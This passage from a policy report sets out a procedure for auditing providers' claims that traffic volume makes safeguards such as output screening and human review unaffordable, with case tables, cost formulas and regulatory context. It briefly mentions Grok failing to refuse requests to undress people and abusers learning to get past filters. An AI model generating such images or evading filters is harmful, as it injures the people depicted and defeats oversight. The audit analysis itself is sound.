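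The pilot also excluded all traffic from business customers and from the API, the interface through which software developers use Claude. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and people who plan to misuse the tool may be less likely to agree. Misuse rates measured on these samples might not apply to the excluded traffic.

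Anthropic found the pilot slow and "resource intensive", and has not decided how far to expand it. Most of the work Anthropic describes is refining questions, conducting legal and privacy reviews, and reading the results. The Stanford study produced 891 clusters, and reading their descriptions at an assumed two minutes each would take about 30 hours, whether the sample came from a million conversations or a billion. Anthropic would need more staff to support more studies, but an increase in Claude's users would not by itself add to that need.

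## An audit procedure drawn from the cases

The amount of material was a serious obstacle in only one of the nine cases, the dispute over ChatGPT's stored conversations. Even there it mattered mainly for the largest sample the publishers wanted, and they dispute OpenAI's account of what it could search. The other safeguards ran into different limits:

| Case | Safeguard | What was supposedly too much | What limited it in practice | Who could check |
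|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's Content ID | Matching uploads with copyrighted works | 24 hours of new video a minute | Errors, since a match cannot show who has a licence | Researchers, by uploading test files |
| Meta, TikTok and YouTube | Moderating posts | 350 million photos a day on Facebook alone | Errors, especially in some small languages, and human review | The European Commission and paid auditors, in part |
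| Zefr's experiment | Reviewing videos | The price of human review | Human review, and false alarms when violations are rare | Anyone willing to label a sample |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Output screening for weapons | The "scale and diversity" of what models can do | Computing at first, then errors, which affect scientists most | Anthropic for costs, outside testers for the defences |
| Grok's images | Refusing to undress people | Nothing, since xAI did not cite volume | Apparently will, and perhaps staffing | Anyone, while the requests and pictures were public |
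| Dangerous ChatGPT conversations | Abuse monitoring | Emergencies too rare to detect easily | The threshold for calling the police, human review and privacy | OpenAI, and courts once people sued |
| The US cloud proposal | Customer vetting | The cost of identity checks | False documents, hijacked accounts, and fixed costs for small firms | Providers, from their records of banned accounts |
| The ChatGPT logs | Searching stored conversations | Tens of billions of conversations | Computing for the largest samples, privacy for the rest | A court, with witnesses under oath |
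| Anthropic's pilot | Studying patterns of use | More messages than any team could read | Privacy reviews and staff time | Three invited research groups, which saw no conversations |

Outsiders could check a safeguard on their own only when the traffic was public or they could create test items themselves. Otherwise they needed the provider's cooperation or a legal power. The procedure below therefore starts with work an auditor can do from documents and price lists. Only step 5 requires access to private traffic.

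### Step 1: Make the provider state its claim in numbers

To make the claim "we are too big" testable, the provider has to name the safeguard, the volume and the errors it will tolerate. For example, it could say, "We cannot screen every answer for help with weapons, because at a billion exchanges a day we would refuse more than one harmless request in 10,000."

The volume figure should cover only the traffic the safeguard would check, counted in the unit it would check (messages, conversations or accounts). The provider should also state the largest share of violations it is willing to miss and the largest share of harmless items it is willing to flag.

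Some companies don't have these figures. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legal notices to four makers of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. It asked for the error rate of each tool they used to detect harmful material. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises the answers:

- Chub AI had no error rates.
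- Nomi had once had them for some tools but no longer recorded them.
- Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low.
- Character.AI answered that its methods did not produce an error rate, but that it did measure precision and recall.

eSafety had also asked for the wrong number. It defined the error rate as the share of all predictions that are wrong, which reveals little when violations are rare. Character.AI's precision and recall would have been more useful, but the published findings don't include them.

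A provider that has never measured a safeguard's errors may still be right that it would make too many of them, but the provider is guessing, and the auditor should record that.

### Step 2: Decide what kind of claim it is

The auditor should write down whether the provider's objection is about feasibility, cost, errors or privacy, and ask the provider to confirm it in writing. If the provider later changes its argument, the auditor can settle the first claim before examining the new one.

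It also helps to ask whether the objection would apply to a service a thousandth of the size. If it would, as is true of most objections about rarity or privacy, the objection does not depend on volume.

### Step 3: Rebuild the cost per item

An auditor can estimate most of the inputs to the cascade formula without the provider's help. The auditor can work out the cost of the automatic check from price lists and the length of a typical exchange. Anthropic's published escalation rate is a starting point for similar kinds of screening. To estimate the cost of human review, the auditor can time a few people reviewing sample conversations and use job advertisements to estimate their pay.

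The auditor should calculate low and high cost estimates, and separate the cost of building and testing the system from the cost of running it. If even the high estimate is affordable, the provider has to explain what is missing from it. If only the low estimate is affordable, the auditor should find which input causes the difference. For the US cloud proposal, that input was the number of companies, so a better estimate of the hourly wage would hardly have narrowed the range.

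### Step 4: Compare the provider with itself and its rivals

An auditor should look first at what the provider already checks for billing, spam or copyright, and then at what its competitors do. The four companion companies show how useful such a comparison can be. These are their answers about screening for new child sexual abuse material, meaning material that is not already on a list of known images:

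| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None dedicated |
| Relevant models with screening of users' prompts | All | Half, plus a sixth that a partner screened | Two-thirds | 56%, using only a list of banned words |
| Relevant models with screening of answers | All | Two-thirds | Half | None |

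Character.AI is the largest of the four companies and screened the most. The companies with gaps were smaller, so high traffic is unlikely to explain the gaps. A shortage of staff is a more likely explanation, at least for Nomi. A large provider that says it cannot screen its answers would have to explain why Character.AI could.

However, the figures count models, and one model may handle nearly all of a company's traffic. The models whose prompts Nomi did not check for self-harm or pornography included its proprietary model. An auditor should therefore ask what share of exchanges the company screens. The report also contradicts itself, giving the share of Nomi's models without output checks for self-harm as 17% in the text and 83% in the description of the accompanying chart. eSafety did not test any of the companies' answers.

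Differences between companies can also be legitimate. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* cautions that a tool proportionate on one platform may not be on another, because their designs, business models and users differ. The best comparison is with a rival that has similar traffic, users and product.

Comparing a provider with its rivals proves less when every rival lacks the safeguard. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that eSafety had found significant gaps in detection at Apple, Meta, Google and other companies. They may all have found detection too difficult, or they may all have preferred not to pay for it.

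### Step 5: Sample flagged and unflagged traffic

Checking a claim about errors requires two random samples, one of flagged items and one of unflagged items. The formulas for Anthropic's pilot give the size of each sample and the margin of error.

The provider should finalize the list of eligible items before the auditor draws the samples. Reviewers should label each item without knowing whether the filter flagged it. The auditor should report results separately for the groups most likely to suffer from the filter's mistakes, such as scientists or speakers of less common languages.

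The labelling itself is cheap. Having people review 1,000 flagged items at 65 cents each would cost $650. Having a model label 250,000 unflagged items at an assumed half a cent each would cost $1,250, plus the cost of having people check the items it picks out. Anthropic's experience suggests that legal and privacy reviews would take much more work than the labelling.

A provider may have good reasons to refuse access. If it refuses, the auditor should conclude that the claim about errors is untested, and should not treat the refusal as proof that the filter works well enough or that it doesn't.

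### Step 6: Test from outside with ordinary accounts

An auditor can also try the service as a customer, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok and its competitors. A fuller test would include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass a test of only forbidden requests.

The auditor should use accounts that do not reveal who owns them, because a provider that recognised the auditor could apply stricter settings to those accounts than to everyone else's. The auditor should save each request and answer with the date and the model's name, and repeat the test after the provider announces a fix.

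Such tests measure how the service handles the chosen requests, but not how often real users make similar ones. Some tests are unsafe or illegal. Nobody should try to produce child sexual abuse material without legal authority, and a fake threat of violence could send police to somebody's home. For those subjects, the auditor should agree on the test with the provider or leave the testing to the authorities.

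Companies may close test accounts for breaking their terms of use, or sue the people who run them. Australia has considered this problem in an online safety bill. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists "sock puppet identities", or invented accounts, among the bill's provisions on research and access to data.

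### Step 7: Date the conclusion

An audit should state the date of every price and test result, because claims about the cost of computing go out of date quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

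The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Most moderation does not need the newest abilities, so the slower rate may be the better guide. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, also gives a lower overall estimate, 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. None of these figures comes from a test of moderation, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

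A cautious auditor could assume that the price of automatic checks has fallen five-fold in the past year. A provider that rejected a safeguard a year ago because automatic checks would cost $10 million should then expect to pay about $2 million today, plus the cost of switching to a newer model and testing it.

Reviewers' wages don't fall this way. Someone who needs three minutes to read a conversation this year will need about three minutes next year, and their employer must still match what other jobs pay. Human review becomes much cheaper only if fewer items reach people or if a model takes over the work, as is happening at Meta. A claim about the cost of human review therefore stays valid for longer than one about the cost of computing.

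Error rates also change over time. They can fall as models improve, but they can rise as abusers learn how to get past a filter or as the mix of users changes. An auditor could reasonably repeat the cost calculation every six months and the error tests whenever the provider changes its model or its filter.

### A worked example with a billion exchanges a day

Suppose a provider claims that it cannot screen its answers for help with weapons and have people check the results, because it handles a billion exchanges a day. The auditor makes these assumptions:

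| Input | Assumption | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1 billion exchanges | |
| Cost of running the model | 0.2 cents per exchange | $2 million |
| Automatic screening | 1% overhead | $20,000 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 500,000 flags |
| Human review | 65 cents per flag | $325,000 to review every flag |
| Time per review | 3 minutes | 25,000 hours to review every flag |

The overhead and the flag rate are close to Anthropic's published figures, and 65 cents is what Zefr paid for human review of one video. The other inputs are invented.

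The provider could screen every exchange for 1% of what it spends on running the model. Having people review every flag would add another 16% and take about 4,400 full-time reviewers, more than TikTok has for the EU but about half as many as YouTube has worldwide. Reviewing only one flag in twenty would cost about $16,000 a day and take about 220 reviewers.

To reach a verdict, the auditor needs a limit. Suppose that the provider and the auditor agreed in advance that a safeguard is affordable if it adds no more than 5% to the cost of running the model. The total overhead is:

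total overhead = s + f × r × c ÷ m

Here s is the overhead of automatic screening, f is the flag rate, r is the share of flags that people review, c is the cost of one review and m is the cost of running the model for one exchange. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Screening only | Screening, and review of one flag in twenty | Screening, and review of every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
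| None | 1.0% | 1.8% | 17.3% |
| 10 billion exchanges a day | 1.0% | 1.8% | 17.3% |
| Flag rate of 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 163.5% |
| Flag rate of 0.005% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Exchange costs 0.02 cents | 1.0% | 9.1% | 163.5% |
| Exchange costs 6.7 cents | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Screening overhead of 23.7% | 23.7% | 24.5% | 40.0% |
| Review costs $2 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 51.0% |
| Review takes 30 seconds, at the same hourly pay | 1.0% | 1.1% | 3.7% |

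Under the original assumptions, the auditor would reject the provider's claim that it cannot screen its answers. The auditor would accept that having people review every flag costs more than the agreed limit, but not that volume is the reason, because ten times the traffic leaves every percentage unchanged.

Whether a provider can afford human review of every flag depends mostly on the flag rate and the cost of an exchange. Review becomes affordable if the flag rate drops below about 0.012% (one exchange in 8,100) or if the model is expensive. The 6.7 cents in the table is the average cost of a Claude.ai exchange at list prices in Anthropic's 2025 sample, and at that price human review of every flag adds only about 0.5%.

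The conclusion about screening alone changes only if its overhead rises above 5%, as it did with the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The price of a review matters less if the provider reviews only one flag in twenty. At $2 per review (three minutes at $40 an hour), the total still stays under the limit.

Traffic could affect the verdict by making reviewers harder to hire. With ten billion exchanges a day, reviewing every flag would take about 44,000 people, five times as many moderators as YouTube has. The provider might have to raise pay to attract them, which would increase c. If so, it should be able to show that it advertised for reviewers and couldn't find enough at the usual pay.

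These figures show only what the safeguard costs. Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon and that the filter catches 80% of them. Of the 500,000 daily flags, 8,000 would be correct. Reviewers who checked a random twentieth of the flags would see about 400 of the correct ones, enough to measure the filter's precision but not to investigate most of the users. That may be good enough if the filter automatically blocks every flagged answer. If the provider wants to find people who are planning an attack, it should have its reviewers start with the most suspicious flags. If the top twentieth contained half of the correct flags, the reviewers would find 4,000.

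The result would also change over time. Suppose the computing needed for the same performance became 13 times cheaper over a year and wages stayed the same. Screening would cost about $1,500 a day. If the provider kept offering a model of the same quality, running it would cost about $154,000, and reviewing one flag in twenty would add 10.6% instead of 0.8%. That option would then exceed the 5% limit, even though its dollar cost had not changed. If the provider instead spent the same $2 million on a better model, human review would still add 0.8% and screening would add less than 0.1%.

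A limit set as a share of computing costs can therefore make human review look less affordable merely because computing gets cheaper. An auditor should also compare the cost of review with the provider's revenue. In the example, having people review every flag would cost about $119 million a year, which could be trivial for one company and ruinous for another.

### Who can demand the figures

Most auditors have no power to make a provider answer, but some regulators do. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* says that the Australian regulator can order a company to report once or at regular intervals, and can seek civil penalties if the company doesn't comply. When eSafety sent the notices to the companion companies, the penalty could reach A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*.

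eSafety uses the notices to ask how a company meets government standards called the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Its *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) states that companies don't have to meet the standards, but the regulator can obtain information about what they are doing and publish whether they comply. Between early 2022 and July 2026, eSafety issued 27 one-off notices, eight periodic notices and 11 less formal requests, and published eight reports, according to its *Log 207 Document Set* (2026).

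This power has limits. The regulator published the companion companies' answers in March 2026, about six months after the period they described. Chub AI blocked Australian users. Companies also describe their own safeguards when they answer a notice, and those descriptions may be wrong. In November 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that companies' assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work and that regulators need the power to examine the systems directly (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

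Australia's parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that it expands the regulator's powers and raises penalties to 5% of a company's global revenue. The law also covers providers of AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The September draft would have replaced the Expectations and added safety reporting duties, according to *Digital duty of care*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons. Under that draft, the maximum penalty for withholding data or failing to report was a tenth of the penalty for breaching the duty of care, according to another law firm, Lander & Rogers. If the gap is that large, a company with something to hide may choose to withhold data and risk the smaller penalty.

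Under such a law, a provider that cited its hundreds of millions of users could be giving the regulator a reason to expect more of it. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* notes that the review behind the reform called for a service's obligations to reflect its number of users and the risks it creates.

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, asking how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The FTC could use the same power to ask for flag rates, review times and costs. But it can be slow to publish what it learns. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in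 December 2020 and did not publish its staff's report until September 2024, and a cost estimate that old would be of little use for AI.

Outside auditors may soon have access to some of the largest AI companies. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

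The auditors' main task may also be different. The White House wants the controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That goal concerns what models do on their own, whereas most volume claims concern what customers do with them. An auditor could test both, but only if its contract allowed it to draw its own samples of traffic, question engineers and publish its findings. Each company will hire its own auditor, as large platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act, so the auditor may hesitate to ask for terms the company would dislike.

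### Signs that a volume claim is sound

Some volume claims are right, and an auditor should look for evidence in their favour as carefully as for evidence against them. A claim deserves to be taken seriously if several of these are true:

- The cost per item rises with traffic, and the provider can show both the rise and why cheaper methods would not avoid it.
- The work needs people with rare skills, and the provider has tried to hire them at higher pay.
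- The provider has run the safeguard on a random sample of its traffic and shares the flag rate, recall and false-positive rate.
- Rivals with similar traffic and equally strong reasons to act have tried the safeguard and abandoned it.
- The claim concerns a specific job that the provider has timed, and the provider can show that it has no faster method.
- The provider names a price or an error rate at which it would adopt the safeguard.
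- It already runs a smaller version, such as human review of a sample.

Even a sound claim usually rules out only one version of a safeguard. The hypothetical provider can't have people read all 500,000 flags a day within its 5% limit, but it can have them read almost a quarter.
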